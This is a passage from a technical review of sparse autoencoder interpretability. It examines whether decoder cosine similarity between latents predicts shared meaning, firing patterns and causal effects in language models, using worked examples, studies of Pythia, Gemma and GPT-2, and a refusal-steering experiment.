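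The accuracy gap between those two groups of latents also depends on which language models write the explanations and rank the examples. In a check on six dictionaries, it ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points across different choices of models. The correlation of 0.42 could be similarly sensitive to which model writes the explanations.

Explanation similarity also overlaps with activation similarity. The explainer receives only the inputs on which a latent fires, so two latents with the same strongest examples will get similar explanations even if their decoder vectors have different effects in later layers. This may be why Suvorikova and colleagues treat agreement between explanations as a separate kind of similarity, which they leave out of their study.

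Some researchers use the cosine to evaluate explanations instead. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a method for writing explanations, takes the tenth of pairs with the lowest decoder cosines and counts those that are also in the top tenth by explanation similarity as errors by the explainer. But this assumes that latents with dissimilar directions have dissimilar meanings, which is part of what we want to test. The lowest cosines in a dictionary are usually negative, and latents with opposite directions can have related meanings, such as white and black shirts. This measure would penalize an accurate explainer for describing them in similar words.

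### Judging the contexts directly

Zhang and Wang also ran a smaller audit without written explanations. They selected pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 whose latents mostly fire on different tokens, and compared them with otherwise similar pairs whose cosine was below 0.3. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, up to eight contexts for each latent but not the cosine, and asked it whether the two latents represented different members of one category, as "they" and "he/she" are both third-person pronouns. They asked twice for each pair, swapping the order of the latents.

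Both judgements found such a relation for 13.3% of the high-cosine pairs and 3.3% of the low-cosine ones. This difference agrees with the larger study, but the percentages are consistent with groups of only 30 pairs, which would mean four related pairs in the high-cosine group and one in the low-cosine group. The audit also excluded pairs that fire together, which probably include most of the near-copies.

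For more than half of the pairs in each group, GPT-5.6 Sol was unable at least once to assess both latents. If eight real examples are often too few to tell what a latent means, a short explanation based on similar evidence may be partly a guess.

### Missing comparisons

No published study appears to have tested encoder cosine against similarity of meaning. One would expect a relation, since explanations describe when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, an informal replication of Anthropic's 2023 work, found a large group of very rare latents with almost the same encoder vector but different decoder vectors. A single input made 95% of them fire. The same encoder direction appeared in runs with different random starting weights, but the author could not work out what it represented, so these latents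 cannot show whether similar encoder vectors go with similar meanings.

No study appears to have asked people to judge the meanings of latents without knowing their cosines, either. The closest is the survey by Templeton and colleagues, who knew which latents were neighbours. The audit's design would work just as well with human judges. It would hide the cosines, include low-cosine pairs that fire about as often, and let the judges say when the examples are not enough to decide.

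## Do latents with similar directions fire on the same inputs?

Whether a latent fires on an input depends on the encoder vector, the bias and, in some autoencoders, a limit on the number of active latents, but not on the decoder vector. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of sparse autoencoders, describes how training under such a limit can give a latent a decoder vector in the right direction even though the latent hardly ever fires. This happens when another latent nearly always has the larger activation. If latents with similar decoder vectors do fire on the same inputs, the cause must be the training and the data.

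### Why neither measure determines the other

Activation similarity is the average product of two latents' activations, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that it can be either 0 or 1 whether the decoder cosine is 0 or 1, and they give two examples with perfect reconstruction.

In the first case, all activation vectors point along a single direction $\mathbf{g}$ and differ only in their strength $z$. Both latents have the decoder vector $\mathbf{g}$, but one fires when $z$ is at most 2 and the other when $z$ is greater than 2. In the second case, every activation vector is $z(\mathbf{g}_1 + \mathbf{g}_2)$, where $\mathbf{g}_1$ and $\mathbf{g}_2$ are perpendicular, and each latent reconstructs one of these two directions. The table lists the latents' activations for four equally common values of $z$.

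| Strength z | Same direction: latent 1 | Same direction: latent 2 | Perpendicular: latent 1 | Perpendicular: latent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first example, the decoder cosine is 1, but the activation similarity is 0 because one of the two activations is zero on every input. In the second, the decoder cosine is 0, but the activation similarity is 1 because the average product of the activations is 7.5, the same as the average square of either activation.

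An ordinary ReLU encoder could not produce the first example exactly, because a latent that fires more strongly at 2 than at 1 would also fire at 3, but it can produce less extreme cases. The first section's example had decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with encoder vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). If the only inputs are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the latents fire one at a time and their activation similarity is 0. If every input is a multiple of (1.6, 0.8), they always fire equally and their activation similarity is 1. The decoder cosine is 0.6 in both cases because the weights are the same. The same construction works for any decoder cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

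Activation similarity depends on the texts as well as the weights. Suvorikova and colleagues measured this in five dictionaries for TinyStories-1M, a very small language model. The mismatch in activations between dictionaries was about 2.6% larger on stories about families than on stories about animals. Roughly a third of that difference came from changes in which latents fired together, and the rest from changes in how much each latent contributed. The decoder cosines were the same for both topics because they depend only on the weights.

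### Close agreement between two dictionaries

The proof doesn't show how often trained latents behave like these examples. Leask and colleagues compared the two measures for pairs of latents, one from a dictionary of 768 and one from a dictionary of 1,536. Both dictionaries were trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, a straight-line relation accounted for 87% of the variation (R² = 0.87, a correlation of about 0.93). In one pair with a decoder cosine of 0.99, both latents fire strongly on the word "with".

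Leask and colleagues describe the cut-off as a decoder cosine of 0.5, but Bussmann and Leask say in their earlier post that they used pairs above 0.5 on both decoder cosine and activation similarity. This excludes pairs with, for example, a decoder cosine of 0.9 and an activation similarity of 0.1, so the result would be 0.87 however many such pairs the dictionaries contained. The result shows that, among pairs already fairly alike in both respects, those with closer directions also fire more alike, but it doesn't measure how likely a pair with a high decoder cosine is to fire together.

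The result also leaves out nearly all pairs. The two dictionaries form about 1.18 million pairs, and even if every latent in the larger one had five partners with cosine similarity above 0.5, these would be only 0.65% of the total. Latents in pairs below 0.5 could still fire on the same inputs, as in the second example from the proof.

The comparison also doesn't cover two latents in the same dictionary. As with explanations, many close matches between dictionaries are copies of the same latent. Copies in different autoencoders can fire on the same inputs without making either autoencoder worse. But when a single dictionary limits how many latents can be active at once, a second copy takes the place of a latent that could add more to the reconstruction.

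### Firing overlap within one dictionary

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang examined pairs from the same dictionary. They started with the pairs from their study of explanations and kept those whose latents each fired at least 20 times in the evaluation texts. For each latent, they recorded the set of token positions where it fired, $S_i$. They then measured what fraction of all the positions in either set the two latents share, and what fraction of each latent's own positions the other covers:

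$$J = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|}, \qquad C_i = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i|}, \qquad C_j = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_j|}.$$

Zhang and Wang call a pair duplicate-like if $C_i$ and $C_j$ are both at least 0.8, and nested if the larger is at least 0.8 and the smaller is at most 0.6. They call a pair separate if $J$ is at most 0.1 and neither $C_i$ nor $C_j$ exceeds 0.2, and partially overlapping if it fits none of these definitions. The percentages below are averages over dictionaries. For the last two columns, Zhang and Wang matched high-cosine pairs to low-cosine pairs from the same dictionary whose latents fired about as often.

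| Firing pattern | All pairs with decoder cosine of at least 0.7 (95% interval) | Matched pairs, at least 0.7 | Matched pairs, below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 21.5% (17.6 to 25.6) | 21.6% | 80.0% |
| Nested | 15.3% (11.5 to 19.3) | 16.1% | 1.2% |
| Duplicate-like | 29.9% (25.1 to 34.9) | 27.4% | 2.1% |
| Partial overlap | 33.3% (28.8 to 37.8) | 34.9% | 16.7% |

A high decoder cosine is evidence that two latents fire together. Among the matched pairs, the odds of falling outside the separate group are more than 14 times as high when the cosine is at least 0.7 as when it is below 0.3. But fewer than a third of the high-cosine pairs fire on nearly the same positions, and about a fifth hardly ever fire together.

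A low cosine is also less informative than the last column might suggest, because some of the overlap there may be due to chance. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 30% of tokens would each fire on 30% of the tokens where the other fires, and so count as partially overlapping. If Zhang and Wang's sample left out near-copies, duplicates are more common among all high-cosine pairs than in the table.

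### A latent for "the" and a latent for possessives

Zhang and Wang studied a separate pair in detail, the two determiner latents mentioned earlier, which have a decoder cosine of 0.74 and an encoder cosine of 0.21. Both latents come from a dictionary for layer 8 of Pythia-160M that has 65,536 latents and keeps the 80 largest activations on each token. One fires on the definite article, "the" or "The", and the other on possessives, such as "whose" and the ending "'s".

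In 192 passages from Wikipedia, each cut to at most 128 tokens, the article latent fired 316 times and the possessive latent 57 times. They fired together seven times, which is 2% of the article latent's firings and 12% of the possessive latent's. If each latent had the same activation every time it fired, their activation similarity would be 7/√(316 × 57), or about 0.05. Two independent latents that fired this often would fire together about once on average, so these two fire together more often than expected by chance, but still rarely.

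To find out whether the two decoder vectors have similar effects, Zhang and Wang wrote 20 prompts that "aim" could plausibly continue, such as "The committee's primary" and "His ultimate". They dropped two prompts because the possessive latent was already active on the last token. On each of the other 18, they scaled one decoder vector to 5% of the typical activation vector's length and added it to the activation vector at the last token. They ran the remaining layers and recorded how much the model's score for "aim" changed.

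The article latent's vector raised the score by 0.56 on average, with increases on 15 of the 18 prompts. The possessive latent's vector raised it by 0.61 on average, with increases on 16. Two other latents fired about as often but had decoder vectors almost perpendicular to these, and their vectors raised the score by about 0.11 on average. The difference between the two pairs was 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.60.

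Zhang and Wang also report a cosine of 0.94 between the effects of the two vectors. They measured each vector's effect on the score for "aim" in 18 prompts, not its effects across the model's whole vocabulary, and compared the two lists of 18 changes. Some agreement is expected because the decoder vectors themselves have a cosine of 0.74. If the direction that most affects the score varied randomly from prompt to prompt, the effects would also have a cosine of about 0.74. The higher value suggests that, for this word, later layers respond mainly to what the vectors have in common. But Zhang and Wang chose "aim" after exploratory tests, so other words may not show the same agreement.

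The test also adds each vector in places where neither latent fires. It shows that the latents' directions have similar effects on one word, but not that the latents have similar effects in ordinary text, where they usually fire on different tokens.

Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. In another set of dictionaries, they searched for pairs of latents that had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, had an encoder cosine of at most 0.4, and fired separately. Between 2.6% and 3.8% of the pairs with high decoder cosines met all three conditions, depending on how many latents the dictionary used per token.

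This is far below the 21.5% in the table, and the encoder condition probably explains much of the gap. Two latents can fire separately even if their encoder vectors are quite similar. In the earlier calculation, which assumed normally distributed activations and a threshold of three standard deviations, two latents with an encoder cosine of 0.7 would each fire on only about 17% of the other's inputs, so the pair would count as separate.

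### How splitting explains the results

Splitting one feature between latents produces similar decoder vectors with separate firing, and it also explains why a comparison between dictionaries can miss such pairs. In the model that Suvorikova and colleagues use, one dictionary has a parent latent with activation $z$. A second dictionary replaces it with several children, all with the parent's decoder vector. Each child fires at strength $z$ on its own share of the inputs and is silent elsewhere. If $m$ is the parent's mean squared activation and $m_i$ is the part that child $i$ takes over, then

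$$\rho_{\mathrm{act}}(\text{parent}, \text{child } i) = \sqrt{m_i/m}.$$

Suppose two children take over 64% and 36% of a parent latent's mean squared activation. Their activation similarities with the parent are 0.8 and 0.6, and their activation similarity with each other is 0, although all three decoder cosines are 1.

A comparison between the two dictionaries pairs the parent with each child. It doesn't pair the two children with each other, because they are in the same dictionary. That takes a comparison within a dictionary, like Zhang and Wang's. Requiring both measures to exceed 0.5, as Bussmann and Leask did, would also remove any child that takes over less than a quarter of the parent's mean squared activation. A result of 0.87 between dictionaries is therefore compatible with many pairs within each dictionary that fire separately.

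The studies also measured shared firing differently. Activation similarity gives more weight to strong activations, while Zhang and Wang count every position equally. Suppose two latents both fire at strength 10 on the same 10 positions, and each also fires alone at strength 1 on 45 others. Their activation similarity is 0.96, but they share only 10% of their combined positions, and each fires on only 18% of the other's positions. Zhang and Wang would classify them as separate. Some of the 21.5% may therefore be pairs that fire most strongly on the same positions.

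### Why an autoencoder splits features

Splitting can reduce the number of latents that an autoencoder needs on each input. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and one for each shape has six latents, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with one latent for each combination has nine, and a blue square activates only one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" have a decoder cosine of 0.5, because half of each vector's squared length comes from the "blue" direction. Yet no two of the nine latents fire on the same object.

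A stronger shared component raises the cosine. Suppose that articles and possessives each have a specific direction and share a "determiner" direction that is $c$ times as strong, and that all three directions are perpendicular. The decoder cosine is then $c^2/(1+c^2)$, the same as for two latents that absorb the same general feature. It equals 0.74 when $c$ is about 1.7. Each encoder vector only has to detect the specific direction, so the encoder cosine can be 0. These values are close to what Zhang and Wang measured, but the match does not establish that the model represents determiners this way. We also can't determine from firing patterns and cosines alone whether splitting or absorption occurred.

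A reader commenting on Bussmann and Leask's post pointed out that latents that result from splitting might combine on the same input, as red, green and blue do to make other colours, rather than being alternatives. The reader proposed checking how often they fire together. Zhang and Wang's table suggests that both patterns may occur, but it includes all pairs with similar directions, whether or not they come from one split feature.

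A sparse autoencoder could split a continuously varying feature into many latents. For example, 20 latents evenly spaced around a circle would each have a decoder cosine of 0.95 with their nearest neighbours, even if only the latent closest to each input fired. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* looked for such crowding but found few near-duplicates in Gemma Scope. In one dictionary of about 262,000 latents, the nearest neighbour of each near-duplicate never fired in more than 250 million tokens. These pairs therefore never fired together, despite having some of the highest decoder cosines in the dictionary. Zhang and Wang's minimum of 20 firings would exclude all of them.

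## Do latents with similar directions have the same effect?

A latent's effect on the model's output depends on when and how strongly it fires, and on how later layers transform its decoder vector. Decoder cosine similarity doesn't measure either of these, because it only compares two decoder vectors at the autoencoder's layer. Later layers can produce opposite effects from nearly parallel vectors, or identical effects from perpendicular ones.

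### Causal similarity as a product

The first section defined causal similarity by removing each of two latents and comparing the resulting changes in the output. Suvorikova and colleagues show that this measure splits into two factors if the output responds linearly. Removing latent $j$ changes the activation vector by $-h_j\mathbf{d}_j$. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation vector into a change in the output (the Jacobian), and suppose it is the same for every input. The output then changes by

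$$\Delta_j = -h_j\,J\mathbf{d}_j.$$

The average dot product of two such changes is $\mathbb{E}[h_jh_k]$ times $J\mathbf{d}_j \cdot J\mathbf{d}_k$. Dividing by the sizes of the changes gives

$$s_{\mathrm{caus}}(j,k) = \rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k) \times \cos(J\mathbf{d}_j, J\mathbf{d}_k).$$

The second factor, which we can call the output cosine, compares the decoder vectors after the later layers have transformed them. It explains why the causal similarity in the first section's example is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 when the later layers leave the vectors unchanged, and 0 when they make the vectors perpendicular.

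Under these assumptions, causal similarity cannot exceed activation similarity. For example, the two determiner latents from the previous section could have a causal similarity of at most about 0.05, although adding either one's vector raised the score for the same word. Whether two latents have "the same effect" therefore depends on whether we remove them where they fire or add their vectors wherever we like, and the output cosine is evidence only about the effect of adding them.

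In a language model, $J$ varies from input to input, so the limit on causal similarity becomes a weighted activation similarity that gives more weight to inputs where the output is more sensitive to the two latents. Suppose two latents each fire at strength one on ten inputs and share only one of them. Their activation similarity is 0.1. If the output is ten times as sensitive to both latents on the shared input as on the others, the limit rises to 100/109, or about 0.92. Latents that never fire together still have a causal similarity of 0.

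The factorisation also assumes that removing a latent is a small change. The output function $F(z) = z + Kz^3$ has slope 1 at zero, so the linear estimate for subtracting 1 from zero is a change of −1. The true change is −1 − $K$, which is much larger in magnitude when $K$ is large. Suvorikova and colleagues bound this kind of error using the size of the activations and the curvature of the output function. They do not measure causal similarity in trained dictionaries, so their results show what can happen, but not how often.

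### Nearly parallel vectors with opposite effects

One of their constructions gives two latents nearly the same decoder vector but opposite effects. Take two perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ and a small number $\epsilon$, and let

$$\mathbf{d}_j = \frac{\mathbf{u}+\epsilon\mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_k = \frac{\mathbf{u}-\epsilon\mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}}.$$

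Latents with similar directions can have opposite effects. Suppose latents $j$ and $k$ have directions proportional to $\mathbf{u} + \epsilon\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{u} - \epsilon\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are orthogonal unit vectors. The cosine between these directions is $(1-\epsilon^2)/(1+\epsilon^2)$, which is 0.98 for $\epsilon = 0.1$. Suppose also that moving the activation vector along $\mathbf{u}$ has no effect on the output, while moving it along $\mathbf{v}$ does. Only the components along $\mathbf{v}$ then change the output, and they have opposite signs. For example, if $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the axes of a two-dimensional space and the output is the second coordinate, removing latent $j$ at strength 10 lowers the output by about 1, and removing latent $k$ at strength 10 raises it by about 1. The cosine between these two output changes is −1.

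A shared direction with no effect at all is an extreme case. More generally, suppose that moving along $\mathbf{u}$ changes the output $r$ times as much as moving along $\mathbf{v}$, and that these two changes are perpendicular. For a decoder cosine of $c$, the output cosine is then

$$\frac{r^2(1+c)-(1-c)}{r^2(1+c)+(1-c)}.$$

| Decoder cosine | Output cosine, r = 3 | Output cosine, r = 0.3 | r at which the output cosine is 0 |
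|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | −0.57 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | −0.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Near-copies are fairly unlikely to have opposed effects, because the output would have to be less than a tenth as sensitive to their shared direction as to the difference between them. At the usual cosine threshold of 0.7, it would only have to be less than half as sensitive. This could happen in practice if latents in ordinary dictionaries share high-variance directions that the output hardly uses.

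Conversely, perpendicular directions can have the same effect. If the output is the sum of two coordinates, adding the decoder vector (1, 0) or (0, 1) changes it by the same amount, so the two vectors have an output cosine of 1.

### A cosine depends on the inner product

Both examples work because the ordinary dot product weights every direction in activation space equally. A different inner product, $\mathbf{d}_j^\top M\,\mathbf{d}_k$, weights some directions more than others, which changes the cosine. The output cosine uses $M = J^\top J$, which weights directions by their effect on the output.

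The ordinary dot product depends on the coordinates in which the model happens to store its activations. If we stretch the activation space tenfold along $\mathbf{v}$ and divide by ten the weights that the rest of the model applies to that direction, the model's output does not change. But the two vectors above, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, now point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine falls from 0.98 to 0.

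Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, raise this problem for the last layer, where the model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final activation vector by that token's output vector. Any invertible transformation of the activation vectors, combined with a matching one of the output vectors, leaves every prediction unchanged. They propose a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a male or a female, are perpendicular. Under the assumption that such concepts are also statistically independent across the vocabulary, they estimate it from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the output vectors. For directions in the final activation vector, such as decoder vectors, the inner product is

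$$\mathbf{d}_j^\top\,\Sigma\,\mathbf{d}_k.$$

The causal inner product of two vectors is, up to a constant factor, the dot product of their changes to the token scores, after subtracting the average change from each. The subtraction is harmless because raising every score equally doesn't change the predicted probabilities. So at the last layer, if we ignore the normalization step before the scores, the causal inner product gives the output cosine.

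Most dictionaries are trained on middle layers, where a direction's effect also depends on all the later layers. One could average $J^\top J$ over a sample of texts and use that average to compare every pair of latents in the dictionary, just as one can estimate the activation covariance once to compare encoder vectors. But unlike decoder cosine, this requires running the model.

### Transitions between latents

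Droste and colleagues instead measured whether removing one latent changes another. They used three autoencoders for Pythia-160M: one for the residual stream after layer 7, one for the residual stream after layer 8, and one for the output of layer 8's multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP processes each token position separately and adds its result to the residual stream. They looked for triples in which a state latent from layer 7 and an update latent from the MLP together predict a target latent after layer 8.

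They found about 199 million raw triples in 20 million tokens of text. They removed those with too little data, favoured those with strong activations in which the MLP changed the target a lot, and kept 262,735. To test each triple, they took positions where both the state latent and the update latent were active, subtracted the update latent's contribution from the MLP output, encoded the altered residual stream again, and measured the change in the target's mean activation. They called the effect strong if the mean rose or fell by at least two of the target's standard deviations.

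The table groups the triples by the decoder cosine between the update latent and the target.

| Update-target cosine | Triples | Strong effects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 2,644 | 1,622 | 61.3% |
| Below 0.5 | 256,880 | 34,249 | 13.3% |
| All | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% |

A cosine of at least 0.7 is good evidence of a strong effect. Such cosines are about 14 times as common among triples with strong effects as among the rest, so observing one raises the probability of a strong effect from 14.5% to 70.2%. A lower cosine is poor evidence against a strong effect and reduces the odds by less than 6%, because nearly all triples have low cosines whether or not their effects are strong.

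In the same data, a search for cosines of at least 0.7 would miss 88.0% of the 38,125 strong triples, because neither the state latent nor the update latent had a cosine that high with the target. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would still miss 62.1%.

These percentages apply only to the selected triples. The selection required the latents to be active together and favoured targets that the MLP changed, so strong effects would be much rarer among random pairs of latents. The triples are also not independent, because the same update-target pair can appear in several triples with different state latents.

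The threshold for a strong effect may also be lenient for rare latents. Suppose a target fires with strength 1 on one token in a thousand. Its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.032, so a change of 0.064, or 6% of its usual strength, would count as strong. Some of the low-cosine effects may therefore be small relative to the target's normal activation.

In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues removed state latents and measured the update latents instead. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9% passed the same threshold, with a median effect of 40.6 standard deviations. The MLP's computation lies between the two latents in each pair, so a state latent can activate an update latent even if their directions aren't similar.

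### The weaker result in Gemma

Droste and colleagues used public autoencoders for layers 21 and 22 of Gemma-3-4B, a larger Google model. They tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples, and 12,139 had strong effects. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of these and below 0.4 in 18.9%, much smaller shares than in Pythia.

They also ranked triples by update-target cosine alone, and the top 30,000 included 68.2% of the known strong triples. The top 30,000 by state-target cosine included 13.8%, barely more than the about 13% expected from a random 30,000 of the 231,198 triples. Update-target cosine was therefore much more informative here, which is unsurprising because the experiment removed the update latent and left the state latent in place.

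Most of the Gemma triples were not tested, so we don't know what share of all Gemma's strong effects have low cosines. The ranking favoured targets whose activation depends on the combination of state and update, so that share could be higher or lower among the tested triples than among the rest. The comparison also uses only one pair of layers from each model, and the two sets of autoencoders differ in size and training, so the gap between 88.0% and 53.6% has no single obvious cause.

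### What the target's encoder picks up

A strong effect at a low decoder cosine does not require any complicated interaction. The MLP adds its output directly to the residual stream that the target's autoencoder encodes, with no other layer in between. If the target has encoder vector $\mathbf{w}_t$ and the update latent contributes $h_u\mathbf{d}_u$, removing that contribution changes the target's encoder sum by

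$$-h_u\,(\mathbf{w}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_u).$$

This expression doesn't include the target's decoder vector, so decoder cosine predicts the effect only to the extent that the target's encoder and decoder vectors point the same way. When the encoder filters out interference, the two vectors point in different directions.

Latent 1 in the first section's example has decoder vector (1, 0) and encoder vector (1, −0.75). The table shows how its encoder sum changes when we remove three different contributions, each of strength 2.

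| Decoder vector removed | Decoder cosine with latent 1 | Dot product with latent 1's encoder vector | Change in latent 1's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.75 | +1.5 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 1.25 | −2.5 |

The contribution with a cosine of 0.6 has no effect, while the perpendicular one has a large effect.

We can also work out how loosely decoder cosine constrains the effect. Let $e$ be the cosine between the target's own encoder and decoder vectors, and $c$ the decoder cosine between the update latent and the target. The cosine between $\mathbf{w}_t$ and $\mathbf{d}_u$ must then lie within

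$$ce \pm \sqrt{(1-c^2)(1-e^2)}.$$

With $e = 0.7$, the cosine between the target's encoder and the update latent's decoder can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1 if the decoder cosine is 0.7, and from −0.71 to 0.71 if it is 0. A high decoder cosine therefore nearly guarantees that the target's encoder responds positively to the update latent, though the response may be weak. When the decoder cosine is low, the response can have either sign and a wide range of sizes. This matches the pattern in the Pythia data.

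The size of the effect also depends on $h_u$, so a strongly active latent can have a large effect even if the dot product is small. The Pythia autoencoders keep only the 100 largest activations, so removing a contribution can also move the target into or out of the top 100 by changing the values of other latents.

Droste and colleagues interpret the low-cosine transitions as interactions that depend on the earlier state. That may be right for some of them, because whether the target is near its threshold depends on everything else in the residual stream. But they compared decoder vectors only with each other. Computing $\mathbf{w}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_u$ for the same triples would require only the weights and would show how many of the missed effects come from using the wrong vector for the target.

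### Crowded neighbourhoods and steering

Researchers also use decoder vectors for steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the cosines between a latent and its neighbours predict how strongly it must be steered to have an effect. They chose latents that fired more on prompts about unsafe topics than on neutral text. They added each latent's decoder vector at increasing strengths, from 0.25 to 20, and recorded the lowest strength that raised the share of refusals on 100 prompts by ten percentage points.

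They measured crowding as a latent's mean cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. A negative correlation in the table means latents in crowded neighbourhoods needed less steering.

| Model and layer | Latents that reached the threshold | Correlation among those latents | Correlation including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 88 of 100 | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, larger dictionary | 89 of 100 | −0.44 | −0.39 |
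| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 73 of 100 | −0.51 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 73 of 75 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 54 of 100 | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 of 300 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 of 300 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 98 of 113 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Crowding is thus modestly related to the cost of steering in most settings, but it poorly predicts whether steering works at all. Including the latents that never reached the threshold weakened the correlation in every Gemma setting in the table. In Qwen3-8B, the latents that failed to reach it tended to be in more crowded neighbourhoods. Khan and colleagues found no clear relation at layer 24 of the smaller Gemma model, but steering there often made the text incoherent.

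The strength a latent needs to work can be predicted only as a rough ranking. Most latents that worked needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5, and a regression on crowding and two other measures explained less than 7% of the variation in required strength among held-out latents. The study covers one behaviour, and its keyword test caught only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified.

Khan and colleagues suggest that steering a crowded latent also steers its neighbours, since adding $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j$ moves the activation vector by $\alpha c$ along any neighbour whose cosine similarity with $\mathbf{d}_j$ is $c$. But the autoencoder is not part of the model, so adding a given vector has the same effect whether the dictionary has 50 similar vectors or none. Crowding therefore cannot itself make steering more effective. It can only indicate that the model's refusals are sensitive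 to the region of activation space where the latent lies.

Another of their results fits this reading. In a set of 73 latents, the neighbours of easy-to-steer latents had a mean cosine of 0.129 with an average refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of hard-to-steer latents. But a latent whose neighbours point towards refusal probably points that way itself. Comparing latents that have the same cosine with the refusal direction would show whether their neighbours add any information about how easy a latent is to steer.

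### Removing the latent closest to a known feature

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tests the link between cosine similarity and effect in a small model whose true features are known. Its author, an independent researcher, trained a network to compress 32 artificial features into eight dimensions, and the network represented 22 of them well. The author then trained two autoencoders on the compressed vectors, each with 128 latents. One kept the four largest activations and recovered the features well, while the other kept the 13 largest and recovered them badly.

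For each of the 22 features, the author took the latent whose decoder vector had the highest absolute cosine with the feature's direction. They then set that latent's activation to zero, with only that feature present, and measured the effect on the network's output. The ablation specificity is the fall in that feature's output divided by the average change in the other outputs.

Across both autoencoders, the correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of the specificity was 0.657, so closer matches tended to have more specific effects. This figure depends on how the calculation treated specificities of zero, which have no logarithm. Many specificities were zero because the latent never fired when its feature appeared alone, so removing it did nothing. This happened with 17 of the 22 matched latents in the badly performing autoencoder and two of the 22 in the better one.

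The abstract gives the 17 of 22, or 77%, as a share of features with a cosine of at least 0.90, but the detailed results count all 22 matches regardless of cosine. Those results identify only one of the 17 as reaching 0.90, with a cosine of 0.92. The figure is mainly evidence that a bad autoencoder has bad matches, and much weaker evidence that high cosines are misleading.

A later run with stricter control of randomness counted only matches with a cosine of at least 0.90. Two of the 22 matches never fired in the better autoencoder, and three of the 18 never fired in the worse one. The correlation between cosine and specificity was 0.859 for the better autoencoder and 0.471 for the worse one. The lower correlation is based on 18 matches, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.8.

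All five silent matches in this run came from ignoring the sign of the cosine. The network had stored some features in pairs with opposite directions, and the autoencoder had learned one latent for each pair. That latent fired for one feature and had a cosine of about −1 with the other, so a reader who kept the sign would not have expected it to fire for both. When the author steered with the reversed decoder vector, the other feature's output rose and the remaining outputs changed little. The direction therefore correctly predicted the effect of adding the vector, even though removing the latent had no effect on that feature's output.

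The audit used one training run per autoencoder for these results, and it compared latents with features, not with each other. The author also tried the method on a public dictionary for GPT-2 small, using example prompts to estimate directions for 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a latent with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those latents never fired on its concept. The median ablation specificity was 1.63, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.34, so the seven matches cannot show whether the relation seen in the small network also holds in a language model.

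## Individual cases in which the cosine misleads

The cosine between two latents' directions can mislead. Some pairs of latents have nearly identical vectors but nothing identifiable in common. Other pairs point in opposite directions because they share one feature, and some are nearly perpendicular even though one latent responds to a special case of what the other responds to.

### Rare latents with one encoder direction

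The oldest case comes from *Open Source Replication and Commentary*, Neel Nanda's 2023 replication of Anthropic's work on a one-layer model. About 60% of the latents in his dictionary fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and he could not interpret this group. Of these rare latents, 97.5% had an encoder vector whose cosine with the group's mean was above 0.95, so any two of those vectors must have a cosine of at least 2 × 0.95² − 1, or about 0.81, with each other.

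The rare latents' decoder vectors were no more alike than random directions, and removing all of these latents lowered the dictionary's reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%. Yet judging by encoder cosine alone, most of the dictionary would appear to consist of copies of one latent.

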